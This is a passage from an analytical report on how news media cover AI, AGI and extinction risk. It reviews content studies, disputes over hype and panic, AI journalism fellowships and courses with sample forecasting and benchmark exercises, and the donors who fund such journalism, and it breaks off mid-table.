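A critic of alarmism could truthfully write "one in fourteen", and someone who thinks the press neglects the subject could write "one in thirty-six". Trends can also be described in opposite ways. Suppose a newspaper runs 400 articles on AI one year, 20 of which mention extinction, and 2,000 the next year, 60 of which do. The number of articles mentioning extinction has tripled, but their share of AI coverage has fallen from 5% to 3%. This problem arises in practice because AI coverage surged in 2023. Counting mentions also gives a remark in an article's last paragraph the same weight as a front-page story about extinction.

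### AGI and extinction as topics

The longest series comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017), which covers the New York Times from 1986 to mid-2016. Fast and Horvitz extracted some 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" from more than three million articles, and paid three online workers to rate each paragraph. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. The share of AI articles mentioning fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from its 1980s level, but that level was very low, and there were only 231 mentions in thirty years.

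Even the figure of 231 is approximate, because Fast and Horvitz counted a hope or fear if a single worker marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about one tag in five was wrong. Requiring two workers to agree removed these errors but missed 41% of the real cases. The rising trend is more reliable than the level, provided workers made similar mistakes on old and new articles.

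Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined coverage from the last year before ChatGPT in much more detail. Three graduate students coded 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, published between July 2021 and June 2022, on 40 variables. The terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" almost never appeared, and reporters who used them tended to criticise them as unrealistic. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and just five mentioned mass job losses. The most common complaint about AI, in 53% of articles, was that it did not work well enough.

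The 27-country sample of Allaham and colleagues mostly covers the period after ChatGPT's release. Extinction and loss of control were by then a regular but minor subject. Half of the articles that reported harms mentioned harms to society, such as deception and lost jobs, and a third mentioned legal matters and rights, including privacy and discrimination. Economic harms alone appeared in 25.3%, about three and a half times the share for existential risk. Environmental damage was the least mentioned of the six categories, at 1.9%.

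Jennifer Sanchis's commercial study in *Perceptions of AI* (2026) tracked sixteen recurring narratives in 6,006 articles from January to June 2026, taken from 500 major outlets in 45 markets. Sanchis works for CARMA, which measures media coverage for corporate communications departments. The top four narratives were AI as a productivity miracle, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and an AI arms race. "AI as an existential threat" was among the sixteen but ranked lower. Loss of human oversight had been the leading risk in 2025 coverage, but in 2026 it fell behind more immediate dangers such as cybercrime and misinformation. The study period ended two months before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, so the ranking may already be out of date.

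None of these studies reports how many stories since ChatGPT have been about AGI itself. Existential risk is the nearest topic with a count, but it is a poor substitute because a reporter can cover a forecast of AGI by 2030 without mentioning extinction. Other schemes for classifying AI news have the same gap. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, cites a proposal to sort AI news into four narratives: existential risk, "effective accelerationism" (the case for building AI as fast as possible), immediate societal risks and a balance of risks. A coder using that scheme would have to classify an AGI forecast by its supposed consequences, and the data would not record the forecast date.

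### Country and politics

Existential risk made up about 9% of harm stories in Europe and the Middle East, its largest share, and its smallest share was in Africa. It accounted for 9.1% of harm stories in right-biased outlets and 6.8% in left-biased ones, using labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent ratings website. Environmental risk had a larger share in left-biased outlets (2.4%) than in right-biased ones (0.7%). These gaps are small enough for errors by the language model to matter.

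*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same team, sorted coverage from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa into seven categories from a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT. Classification was more accurate than in the first study, with GPT-4o's average F1 score rising to 0.90. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of South African harm stories but 25.1% of Israeli ones. Attention to deliberate misuse of AI was lowest in American outlets, at 31.1%, and highest in Australian outlets, at 38.6%.

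This second scheme has no separate category for extinction. It puts extinction under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", a label that applied to 20% of American harm stories and also covers chatbots with flimsy safeguards. GPT-4o made no errors on this category in the test, so the problem is the category's breadth. The researchers had to go back to the articles to find that left-biased American outlets wrote mostly about systems that were unreliable or easy to trick, while right-biased ones concentrated on AI that might cause mass harm or human extinction. The share of stories about catastrophe was therefore well below 20%.

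The split was even sharper on discrimination, where the same label covered different kinds of story. Discrimination featured in 36.1% of harm stories in right-biased outlets and 24.9% of those in left-biased outlets. Right-biased outlets typically reported on chatbots biased against conservatives, or on Google's Gemini depicting America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-biased outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour.

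Neuroscience News' *Partisan Media Bias Shapes AI Sentiment* summarises an analysis of more than 7,500 articles in which liberal-leaning media were more negative about AI than conservative media. Vicsek and colleagues found a similar pattern among their three newspapers. Drawbacks outweighed benefits in 50% of the Washington Post's articles and 43% of the New York Times's, but in only 27% of those in the Wall Street Journal, which is more right-leaning and written for business readers. These findings about tone are compatible with right-biased outlets' greater interest in extinction, since an outlet can cover extinction slightly more often and still be less negative about AI overall. The divide may be largely American. Allaham and colleagues note that Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, found no strong polarisation in 671 British headlines from January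 to May 2023.

### Whom reporters quote

Much of the argument about sources in AI coverage began with a 2018 British study by researchers at the Reuters Institute. Their colleague Nielsen describes it in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Nearly 60% of the articles in the study were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice the share from academia.

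Vicsek and colleagues found company voices in 155 of their 208 articles, government or political ones in 35 and activists in 8. They also recorded whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, and counted university researchers talking about their own systems as having one.

| Sources in the article | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
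| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

This pattern doesn't prove that sources determine tone, because the event being covered may explain both. A product launch brings company spokespeople and good news, while a scandal brings critics and bad news. Reporters can also voice their own doubts without quoting a critic. This is why 38% of the New York Times articles that quoted only people with a stake still emphasised costs. The figure for the Wall Street Journal was 7%.

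The university's account of this research overstated it, much as summaries of forecasts do. Corvinus University of Budapest's *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI's future as much as the technology* (2026) makes a causal claim in its title. A count of newspaper articles cannot support that claim, since the researchers did not measure AI's development. It also calls the New York Times the most critical of the three newspapers, but according to the research paper, the Washington Post was the most critical.

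According to Sanchis, chief executives made up 30% of commentators on AI in the news in early 2026, and other senior executives another 25%. Regulators accounted for 22%, academics for 14%, and campaign groups and think tanks together for 3%. The 30% comes from her chart, but her summary says chief executives were "almost half" of all voices, so her figures need some caution. Comparing her 55% for executives with the British 33% doesn't show that industry's share has grown, because the two studies sampled different countries and counted different things.

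Elon Musk of xAI received 30% of the attention paid to leading company heads, Sam Altman of OpenAI 28% and Dario Amodei of Anthropic 17%. Sanchis found that chief executives were the most positive group of commentators overall. But she attributes Amodei's rise partly to his warnings of catastrophic risk and lost jobs, so stories that rely on company sources can also be frightening.

### The complaint about hype

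Nielsen argues that reporters follow the industry's lead and often take its claims at face value. Testing this requires knowing how many stories begin with a company announcement, whom the reporters quote, and whether they check what they are told. The British study supports Nielsen on the first two points. It also argues that coverage built up the expectation of a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a set of technologies able to solve almost any problem. Nielsen cites a Canadian study that found very few critical voices in established media, and a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive about AI and took an economic angle.

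But a positive story is not necessarily hype, since some products work. Vicsek and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires both extravagant language and a rise in the volume of coverage. By that standard, the three elite American newspapers they studied were not hyping AI in 2021–22. Few articles contained grand promises, typically in a sentence or two linked to someone from the industry, and disappointment with AI was more common. The sample is narrow, though, and comes from a quiet year, so it is weak evidence about local papers or technology websites.

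The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* presents João Magalhães and Rik Smit's study of AI coverage in the New York Times, de Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. The newspapers treated AI's arrival as inevitable and its consequences as uncertain, rather than simply promoting it, and all three compared it to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães argues that this still served the large technology companies, because it left little room for people who think society could refuse the technology. Stories about *when* AGI will come can easily do the same by skipping the question of whether anyone should build it.

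There is therefore good evidence that reporters depend on industry sources, but only weak evidence that they use breathless language, at least in leading newspapers. Whether reporters check claims matters most for forecasts, and these studies contain almost no evidence on that, except that some New York Times journalists added their own doubts.

### The complaint about panic

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who is writing a book on the subject, makes the opposite case in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. She recalls Time magazine's June 2023 cover, "The End of Humanity", and argues that dystopian stories have far outweighed utopian ones. She also thinks reporters fail to explain who is issuing the warnings. She traces the warnings to two overlapping movements, both financed by a few very rich donors. Effective altruism tries to work out where charity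 will do the most good, and the "rationality" community grew up around online forums.

A fair test would need the share of stories mainly about catastrophe, how prominently editors placed them, how many people read them, and whether reporters identified the affiliations of the people giving warnings. Weiss-Blatt's main statistic comes from Roe and Perkins, who found that only 13% of their British headlines concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. The other 87% were not necessarily predictions of catastrophe. Roe and Perkins describe headlines that swung between promise and danger, and readers can infer little about an article from its headline. The five months they studied also included the March 2023 pause letter, so alarm was at a high point.

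She cites a Guardian writer who reported that his article on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as its best-case companion. This suggests that counting articles underestimates how much readers see about such risks. If the 2.8% of AI articles that mention existential risk each drew five times the readership of the rest, they would account for about 12% of all reading about AI. One pair of articles is weak evidence for that multiplier, but it is plausible that articles about existential risk draw more readers. Even at 12%, most of what people read about AI would not mention the subject.

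The low share of campaigners among quoted sources also seems to count against her, since a press heavily influenced by two movements ought to quote them more. In response, she cites Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalists' main forum, LessWrong, as boasting that its ideas have clearly influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If so, warnings could reach the news through company heads. None of these studies reports how often journalists mention such connections, so this part of her complaint remains untested. Her proposal that reporters ask who is warning and who pays for their work is still reasonable, and it applies equally to a company head who promises abundance. She also thinks that extinction stories draw attention away from present harms, though an experiment described by the University of Zurich found that people remained aware of those harms.

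### Hype and panic in the same press

Both complaints can be right about different periods. Weiss-Blatt's best evidence is from the first half of 2023, and she writes that the mood later moved from threat towards opportunity. Sanchis found that this shift then partly reversed, with positive coverage falling from 57% in 2025 to 47% in early 2026 and negative coverage rising from 13% to 28%. The new criticism was mostly about issues such as military use, lawsuits and jobs, so the rise in negative coverage does not prove that panic about extinction is growing. The complaints can also be right about different outlets, as the gap between the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post suggests.

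The two complaints can even apply to the same story. One of the alarmist headlines that Columbia Journalism Review collected from early coverage was "Meet ChatGPT, the scarily intelligent robot who can do your job better than you". It would be hard to classify as positive or negative, because it frightens readers by exaggerating what the product could do. Techdirt's *Overwhelmed By All The Generative AI Headlines?* (2023) called this a "strange synergy" between people who oversell AI and people who spread fear of it. Tone is therefore a poor way to choose between the two complaints. It would be more useful to count how often reporters compare claims about AI's power, whether cheerful or terrifying, with independent evidence.

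## How journalists are trained to report on AI

Checking a claim about AI against independent evidence takes time and technical knowledge. The Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that funds journalism, sees a "knowledge imbalance" about AI in the news industry, especially at local outlets. It runs short, free courses and pays a few journalists a year to carry out one investigation each. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, another non-profit, pays reporters to spend most of a year covering AI in an established newsroom.

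### The Tarbell Fellowship

The fellowship began at Training for Good, an effective altruism charity that helped people early in their careers find jobs where it expected them to do the most good. In its first year, the charity tried about seven programmes and dropped all but one, a fellowship in European technology policy that had placed about half of its twelve fellows at think tanks.

In 2022 Training for Good used the same formula for a journalism fellowship, aimed at reporters who wanted to cover subjects affecting billions of people, such as global poverty, animal welfare and existential risks. More than 950 people applied. The charity had expected to accept up to ten and took five. It offered them weekly online sessions, two weeks of talks and workshops in Oxford, and fortnightly calls with a mentor who was an experienced journalist.

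The original plan did not guarantee fellows a place in a newsroom, but three of the five went to TIME and one to Coda, and the fifth got help freelancing for the New Yorker. Tarbell reported this in a funding application on Manifund, a website where charitable projects look for donors. In the same application, Tarbell announced that fellows in 2024 would cover only AI and that each would have a nine-month placement, working in a newsroom while an outside organisation paid the stipend.

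Tarbell has kept that structure and raised the pay. The terms below come from the Manifund application, Tarbell's call for the 2025 class, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* (Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, 2025), and the center's *Fellowship* page, which describes the class that starts in June 2027.

| Class | Training | Placement | Stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, as planned | About 10 hours a week for three months; two weeks in Oxford | Nine months | Up to $50,000 a year, pro rata |
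| 2025 | Ten weeks; one week in San Francisco | Nine months, extendable up to 24 | Up to $50,000 |
| 2026 | Ten weeks, intensive; one week in the San Francisco Bay Area | Nine months | $60,000–$80,000; senior fellows $90,000–$110,000 |
| 2027 | "Three months", full-time; one week in person | Nine months, with a possible extra year | $75,000–$120,000; senior fellows $115,000–$135,000 |

The 2027 course lasts slightly less than the stated "three months". It runs full-time for nine weeks, from 7 June to 6 August, with an in-person week later in August. The nine weeks alone provide more than twice the hours of the 2024 course. Tarbell's programme began for beginners, but it now competes for people who already have good jobs, and it has raised the requirement for senior fellows from five years of relevant experience to seven.

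Tarbell's 2026 class was scheduled to start its course on 8 June and move into newsrooms in September. By October Tarbell's page displayed the logos of partners including NPR, CBS News, CNBC, USA Today, Fortune, TechCrunch, Scientific American, Science, the Seattle Times and Rest of World, though some of these partners may not have a fellow this year. The 2025 call named twelve hosts, including the Los Angeles Times, the South China Morning Post and specialist newsletters such as Platformer and ChinaTalk. Bloomberg, the Guardian and NBC News also took fellows from that class.

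Applicants for 2027 submit a form, complete a work test, and interview first with Tarbell and then with newsrooms. They usually need the right to work in the United States, Britain or Hong Kong, because the partner newsrooms are there and Tarbell says it rarely sponsors visas.

Tarbell described its ideal applicants for 2025 as people "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". For 2026 it described them as people "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence", which could also include sceptics. Both calls for applications appeared on a forum for effective altruists and counted experience in AI governance or technical research as an advantage.

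*Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, a staff member's post on the same forum, explains the thinking behind the programme. Tarbell did not review the post. The writer believes that AI could cause human extinction but says Tarbell often funds reporting that its staff disagree with or think less important. The writer gives three reasons. The staff may be wrong, and would not find out if they supported only people who agree with them. If every fellow wrote about superintelligence, people would accuse Tarbell of manipulating the press, "and they'd be right". Editors also want ordinary AI stories far more than stories about extinction, which suggests that the host newsroom influences what a fellow writes in a given week more than the course does.

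Tarbell also funds individual stories. In 2025 it planned to give out $350,000 in grants of $1,000 to $15,000. The maximum had risen to $20,000 by January 2026, when Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications*, announced a round open to freelancers and staff reporters worldwide. Grants can cover the journalist's own time. Otoibhi, in *Tarbell Center opens applications for journalism grants on AI reporting*, lists six subjects for the summer round, including accountability reporting on the leading AI companies, military and government uses of AI, and developments in China. Applicants did not need an outlet in advance, though Tarbell preferred projects aimed at influential publications.

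In October 2026 Tarbell began to fund whole teams and programmes, aiming to give at least $10 million by the end of 2027. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026), published by Semafor, describes Tarbell as close to the AI safety movement. According to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026), the first two grants were $250,000 to an investigative team at NPR and $480,000 to "Machine Gods", a new video show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose. The second grant departs from the approach described in the staff member's post, which said that Tarbell concentrates on written news from long-established outlets and leaves podcasts and video to others.

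Tarbell also founded Transformer, a publication on advanced AI for what it calls key decision-makers. Tarbell says on its fundraising page that the New York Times, Politico and the Financial Times have cited Transformer, so the publication may reach the public partly through other reporters.

### The Pulitzer Center's fellowships and courses

The Pulitzer Center has run its AI Accountability Fellowships since 2022. Fellows propose an investigation, and the centre pays for it and provides mentors, without moving them to a new newsroom. In its call for the fifth class, the Pulitzer Center (2026) offered eight to ten journalists up to $20,000 each for reporting and $5,000 for bringing the findings to particular audiences. The reporting money can cover travel, records requests, data analysis and a stipend. Ten full awards would cost $250,000, enough to pay three or four early-career Tarbell stipends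 at the 2026 rates.

The fellowship lasts ten months from September. Fellows must attend a monthly meeting of one and a half to two hours, contribute to at least one call with the wider network and share their methods so that other newsrooms can repeat the work. A monthly training session is optional. Fellows might therefore spend only 15 to 20 hours in compulsory meetings in total, and most of what they learn will come from doing the investigation and talking to mentors.

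The centre has supported 35 fellows from five continents in four years. Earlier projects it lists cover errors in an algorithm that decides who in Peru counts as poor, European exports of facial recognition, and data labellers who may have worked for the American military without knowing it. These projects all concern systems already in use, not AGI. The centre states this emphasis openly, asking for reporting on how companies and governments fund, build and deploy AI and how this affects people.

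Its courses, the AI Spotlight Series, reach more people. They are free and have three tracks, and journalists from poorer countries and under-represented communities get priority. Karen Hao, who has covered AI for MIT Technology Review and the Atlantic, led the design. Recordings, slides and worksheets are online, and the curriculum is available in English, Spanish and Portuguese.

**Introduction to AI Reporting** is open to anyone but designed for reporters on any desk who know little or nothing about AI. The Pulitzer Center gives the examples of an education reporter whose local schools are adopting AI and a breaking news reporter who has to cover Elon Musk's latest claims. The course covers the history of AI, how the technology works, and basic terms such as "neural network" and "deep learning". Instructors then analyze examples of accountability reporting, from quick stories to long investigations.

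**The AI Reporting Intensive** is for journalists who already spend much of their time covering technology. The centre admits 25 to 30 journalists to each round, which consists of three two-hour workshops within a week and takes about eight hours including homework.

- On the first day they study how engineers train a deep-learning model, the difference between supervised learning (from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning (from unlabelled data), and the data skills needed to investigate bias.
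- The second day is about reporting on governments and communities, including how to document harm and how to spend time with the people affected.
- The third day covers generative AI, including "scaling laws", the regular relationships between a model's size, data and computing power and its performance. Participants also learn how to cultivate sources inside companies.

A workshop for story pitches follows. Participants should leave with some practice in using spreadsheets, requesting public records and having outside experts check a draft.

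**An Editor's Guide to AI** is for people who commission and package stories, including social media editors. Instructors compare kinds of AI story and discuss framing, headlines and artwork, and participants learn to question a pitch and spot clichés. This track comes closest to addressing the headline errors in coverage of *AI 2027*, since reporters can do little about a headline that an untrained editor writes later.

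### How the models differ

| | Tarbell Fellowship | AI Accountability Fellowships | AI Spotlight Series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Reporters and subject specialists whom a partner newsroom will take | Journalists anywhere with a promising investigation | Anyone for the introduction; selected applicants for the other tracks |
| What they learn | AI and journalism fundamentals, then the routine of a newsroom | Investigative methods, through a project with mentors | How AI works, how to investigate it, how to resist hype |
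| Work funded | Nine months of AI reporting for a host newsroom | One in-depth project | None directly, though participants can pitch for a grant |
| Results the organisers cite | Jobs at leading outlets, stories in them, journalists supported | New laws, evidence in lawsuits, use in teaching | Skills listed as learning outcomes |

The Tarbell Fellowship is better suited to covering daily AGI news because its fellows are on a news desk when a forecast or a new model comes out. A Pulitzer fellow has months to study one algorithm and no particular reason to cover a forecast. But the Pulitzer model can support a reporter in Lima or Jakarta who could not easily take a newsroom job in New York, and who can see effects of AI that the technology press would miss.

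Two more programmes differ from both. *Tech Policy Press Announces 2026 Fellows* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) introduces ten fellows picked from more than 2,200 applications. They include policy advisers as well as reporters, and the fellowship supports opinion and analysis alongside reporting. The Lenfest Institute's AI programme, which ProPublica has joined, began in 2024 with money and software credits from OpenAI and Microsoft. It helps publishers use AI, which is a different skill from reporting on it. A newsroom could learn to summarise documents very well with a chatbot and still be unable to judge the forecasts of the company that made it.

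### Whether anyone teaches how to read a forecast

The Pulitzer Center's syllabus lists no session on reading a probability forecast, comparing definitions of AGI or interpreting a benchmark score. The closest items are scaling laws, data literacy for investigating bias, and the general aim of avoiding "both hype and unnecessary alarmism". Instructors may well cover forecasts and benchmarks in the recorded sessions, particularly when discussing company claims.

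Tarbell describes its course in broader terms. In 2024 it planned to teach technical and governance fundamentals through lectures, readings and writing assignments, and its 2027 page adds that it grades the assignments. Its calls for applications don't mention a lesson on forecasts, definitions or benchmarks either. The course lasts nine or ten weeks, so the subject probably comes up. MIT Technology Review has also published a Tarbell-supported article called "How to build a better AI benchmark".

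A lesson on these subjects could fit into a two-hour workshop if most of the time went to exercises. It would need to teach more than a checklist of questions to ask forecasters, since reporters also have to be able to work with the answers.

In the forecasting exercise, participants receive an invented forecast made in 2026. It gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 30% by 2032, 50% by 2040 and 70% by 2060. They work out the chance that AGI arrives between 2032 and 2040 (20%) and the chance that it has not arrived by 2060 (30%). The instructor then asks them to suppose that it is January 2029, AGI has not arrived and there is no other news. Arrival before 2029 is now ruled out, so they must recalculate every later probability. The chance of AGI by 2040 becomes (0.5 − 0.1) ÷ 0.9, or about 44%. The new median is the year by which the original forecast gave AGI a 55% chance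 of arriving, which is 2045 if the probability rises in a straight line between 2040 and 2060. The median has moved five years later only because AGI did not arrive before 2029. The headline "Expert delays AGI by five years" would get the dates right but mislead readers into thinking the forecaster had changed their mind.

The same exercise can teach reporters to judge forecasters once the outcome is known. About one in ten events given a 10% chance should happen, so a single one happening does not make the forecast wrong. Forecasters often use the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A single score means little, so a reporter should ask for the average over many questions.

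In an exercise on definitions, the instructor describes an imaginary system that outperforms the best professionals at all desk work but costs ten times as much as they do, then asks whether AGI has arrived. It has not under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which limits the cost to five times that of human labour. The system also fails the AI Impacts definition, which requires machines to be cheaper than workers. It might pass all four of Metaculus's tests for "weakly general" AI, which do not mention cost. Participants then write one sentence for a general reader, giving the answer and naming whose definition they used.

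Participants can do the exercise on benchmarks without knowing the mathematics behind the models. In it, one model answers 30 of 50 questions correctly (60%) and another answers 34 (68%). If the questions are a random sample of a larger field, the margin of error on the 60% is about ±14 percentage points, so the lead could easily be luck. Participants list what else they would want to know before writing that the second model is better: whether the questions had leaked into its training data, who ran the test, how many attempts each model had, whether both models had the same software around them, and, if the story compares the scores with human performance, who the humans were.

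One such workshop would add a third to the Intensive's class time. A shorter version may fit better in the Editor's Guide, since so many forecasts appear in headlines without their conditions.

### What became of the fellows

Tarbell's funding application lists the next steps of four of its first five fellows. TIME hired one, who expected to cover global development, and Semafor hired another, who expected to cover nuclear policy and national security. A third had philanthropic funding to report on risks from AI, and the fourth was preparing a New Yorker article about violence between partners. These are good outcomes for young reporters, but only one of the four planned to specialise in AI, which reflects the programme's broad remit that year.

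The fundraising page, from 2025, counts all former fellows together and reports that 42% "successfully transitioned" to journalism jobs at leading outlets. Others freelanced, stayed at their host newsroom with Tarbell funding or left journalism for work that Tarbell considers valuable. The page does not give the total number of former fellows or how many of them write about AI. The smallest group that would give 42% is twelve people, five of them in such jobs, which would fit the five fellows of 2023 plus a class of seven in 2024. If the group was that small, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 70%.

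Tarbell made a more testable claim in its funding application, written before it had chosen the five fellows it planned for its 2024 class. It gave a 60% chance that "1/5 fellows (or more)" would be covering AI at a major newsroom in five years. It defined a major newsroom as one with at least five million monthly readers, and covering AI as devoting at least 20% of one's writing to it. This forecast is more precise than many forecasts of AGI, and few training programmes publish probabilities for their own results.

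It is also a modest target. If each of five fellows has the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. Setting this to 60% gives p of about 17%, so Tarbell in effect gave each fellow a one-in-six chance. The individual chance would have to be higher if the fellows' fortunes were linked, for instance because a media recession would hurt all of them. The wording is somewhat ambiguous. With seven fellows at the same odds, the chance of at least one success rises to 72%, but "1/5" could also mean a fifth of the class, which for seven people means two. The five years could run from the application or from the end of the fellowship in March 2025, so the forecast can be scored sometime between late 2028 and 2030. Tarbell's Brier score will be 0.16 if the target is met and 0.36 if it is not.

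In the application, Tarbell made an easier prediction about Tarbell Voices, a planned six-month pilot for 10 to 20 writers. It gave a 70% chance that the group would publish at least three articles in major outlets. Each writer was to produce an article a month, so the group would have written 60 to 120 articles, and three would be at most 5% of them.

The Pulitzer Center emphasises the effects of its fellows' stories, such as new legislation in Brazil and evidence for lawsuits, more than the fellows' careers. Varsha Bansal and Tatiana Dias, Pulitzer fellows from the 2022 and 2023 classes, are both 2026 fellows at Tech Policy Press. Bansal has more than a decade of experience as a technology reporter and held another fellowship, at Columbia University, in 2024–25. Dias has been executive editor of Intercept Brasil. Both have kept working on the subject, but at least three organisations could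 list Bansal as a success, and nobody could say how much each one contributed to her career.

### How to find out whether training works

A programme that chooses one applicant in 190 should produce successful journalists even if it teaches them nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of the 950 people who applied in 2022 each had a 40% chance of getting a job at a leading outlet without any help, and the other 900 each had a 2% chance. The average applicant's chance would then be 4%. If the organisers picked five people from the stronger group and the fellowship had no effect, on average two of them would still get such jobs. That 40% success rate would be ten times the average for applicants and close to the 42% that Tarbell reports. The fellowship may well help a great deal, but the 42% figure alone doesn't show whether it does.

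The missing information is what would have happened without the programme. Training for Good planned from the start to estimate each fellow's expected lifetime impact, subtract the impact the person would have had anyway, and allow for how much of the difference was due to its own work. It also planned an outside review for the second half of 2023, partly to guard against its own "motivated reasoning". On its later fundraising page, Tarbell went back to simpler measures, such as the number of journalists supported and the names of the outlets that published them.

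The number of published stories is also a poor measure of training. A placement pays for nine months of a reporter's work, so the number mostly reflects how much reporting time the money bought. Extra reporting time is worth having, but it is not an effect of training. Assessing the training requires judging whether the stories are better than those the same reporter would have written without it.

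Climate journalism offers an older programme for comparison. The MIT Climate Project's *Environmental Solutions Journalism Fellowship 2026 Impact Report* (2026) covers four classes of local reporters since 2021 and counts 104 stories, 1.3 million readers, 1.6 million radio listeners and 133 republications. It states that success also means more and better climate coverage in the long run, but its headline figures measure output and reach, without a comparison group. Some of the testimony is more informative because it identifies a specific change and how the fellowship could have caused it. Dustin Bleizeffer, a reporter in Wyoming, believes the fellowship was integral to persuading his employer to move him from education to energy and climate. The Dallas Morning News set up a climate channel for its staff and began tagging climate stories after a fellow's project. However, these accounts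 come from people with reason to be grateful, and a funder's report is unlikely to feature fellows who did not benefit.

The fairest test of the fellowship's effect would be a lottery. Tarbell could choose twice as many acceptable finalists as it has places, draw the fellows from them at random and follow both groups for several years. Because only chance would decide who got a place, a lasting difference in jobs or in the quality of work would be good evidence that the fellowship had an effect. The analysis would have to keep everyone in the group they were drawn into, including winners who turned the place down, because people who decline may differ from those who accept.

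Choosing fellows by lottery and then comparing their jobs with those of rejected applicants would be slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40% in the share of people with jobs at leading outlets, researchers would need about 80 people in each group. The Pulitzer Center, with eight to ten fellows a year, would need eight years or more to reach that number. Newsrooms might also refuse to replace their interviews with a random draw. A weaker but more practical method is to compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, since these applicants resemble fellows far more than the average applicant does. Tarbell already gives applicants a work test, which could help it find close matches.

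Short courses are much easier to test, and the test can measure skill instead of employment. When the AI Reporting Intensive has more applicants than places, the organisers could randomly assign 30 people to this month's course and 30 to next month's, so the second group would only have to wait a month. Before the second group starts, everyone would get the same forecast document and an hour to write a short news story with a headline. Editors who do not know who has taken the course would then score each story on whether it defines AGI, states any conditions attached to the forecast, gives the forecast's range and mentions the forecaster's interests. With groups of 30, the test would reliably detect only a large improvement, about 0.7 standard deviations in scores, but repeating it over several rounds would reveal smaller ones.

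Such a test would show whether the course works in a classroom. Researchers would still need to check participants' published stories some months later, because people forget what they learned and editors cut caveats. It might be better to randomly assign whole newsrooms to training, so that reporters and editors learn together and trained staff don't pass on what they learned to the comparison group.

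Following individual fellows cannot show whether a placement gives the public an additional AI reporter. If the newsroom would have hired one anyway, Tarbell's money changes who does the job and frees the newsroom's own budget for something else. Researchers could test this by comparing newsrooms that got a fellow with newsrooms that interviewed fellows but did not get one. They would need to know how many of the second group hired an AI reporter within the year, and how much each group published about AI.

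## Who pays for AI journalism and whether it affects coverage

A newsroom that hosts a Tarbell fellow gets a reporter paid by someone else. Most of the money comes from donors who think advanced AI could be very dangerous, and critics argue that this funding pushes coverage towards those donors' fears. AI companies also pay news organisations, sometimes far more, and they too have an interest in what the public reads.

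News organisations usually answer such worries with an editorial firewall, a rule that gives funders no say over what reporters cover or how. Proof News' *Donors* includes a standard version from the Institute for Nonprofit News, an American association. Under this version, the outlet keeps full authority over editorial content and separates coverage decisions from all sources of revenue. The rule forbids donors to order or kill a story, but it doesn't cover their earlier decision about which kind of journalism to fund.

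### Where a fellow's salary comes from

Tarbell's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Training for Good*, a record from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, lists an early grant of $999,000 in September 2023 for the fellowship and for the general costs of the charity that then ran it. The foundation classed the grant as part of its work to grow "the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction".

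Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26.0 million in donations since 2022.

| Funder | Recorded donations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 88.9% |
| Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $2,110,000 | 8.1% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2.3% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 0.6% |
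| Seven small donors | $39,193 | 0.2% |

The database is incomplete. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, ACX Grants and several others, so Coefficient's true share is probably a little lower. The total still includes $28,650 that Tarbell returned in September 2026 to protest one of Manifund's hires.

Some of the donors have had a financial interest in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. *Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?*, an article in the partisan newsletter amuse on X, which is hostile to Tarbell, reports that Tallinn led an investment round in Anthropic in 2021 and that Moskovitz took part. According to the newsletter, Moskovitz and Tuna have since moved a stake worth an estimated $500 million into a non-profit. It also reports that Tarbell refuses money from the leading AI companies but not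 from people who own shares in them, and that $16.8 million of Coefficient's money came in a single award in February 2026. That amount fits Manifund's total. If the date is right, about two-thirds of all the recorded money arrived in 2026.

### Where influence could enter

Donors' money could affect coverage at several points on its way to the reader.

| Stage | Who decides | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
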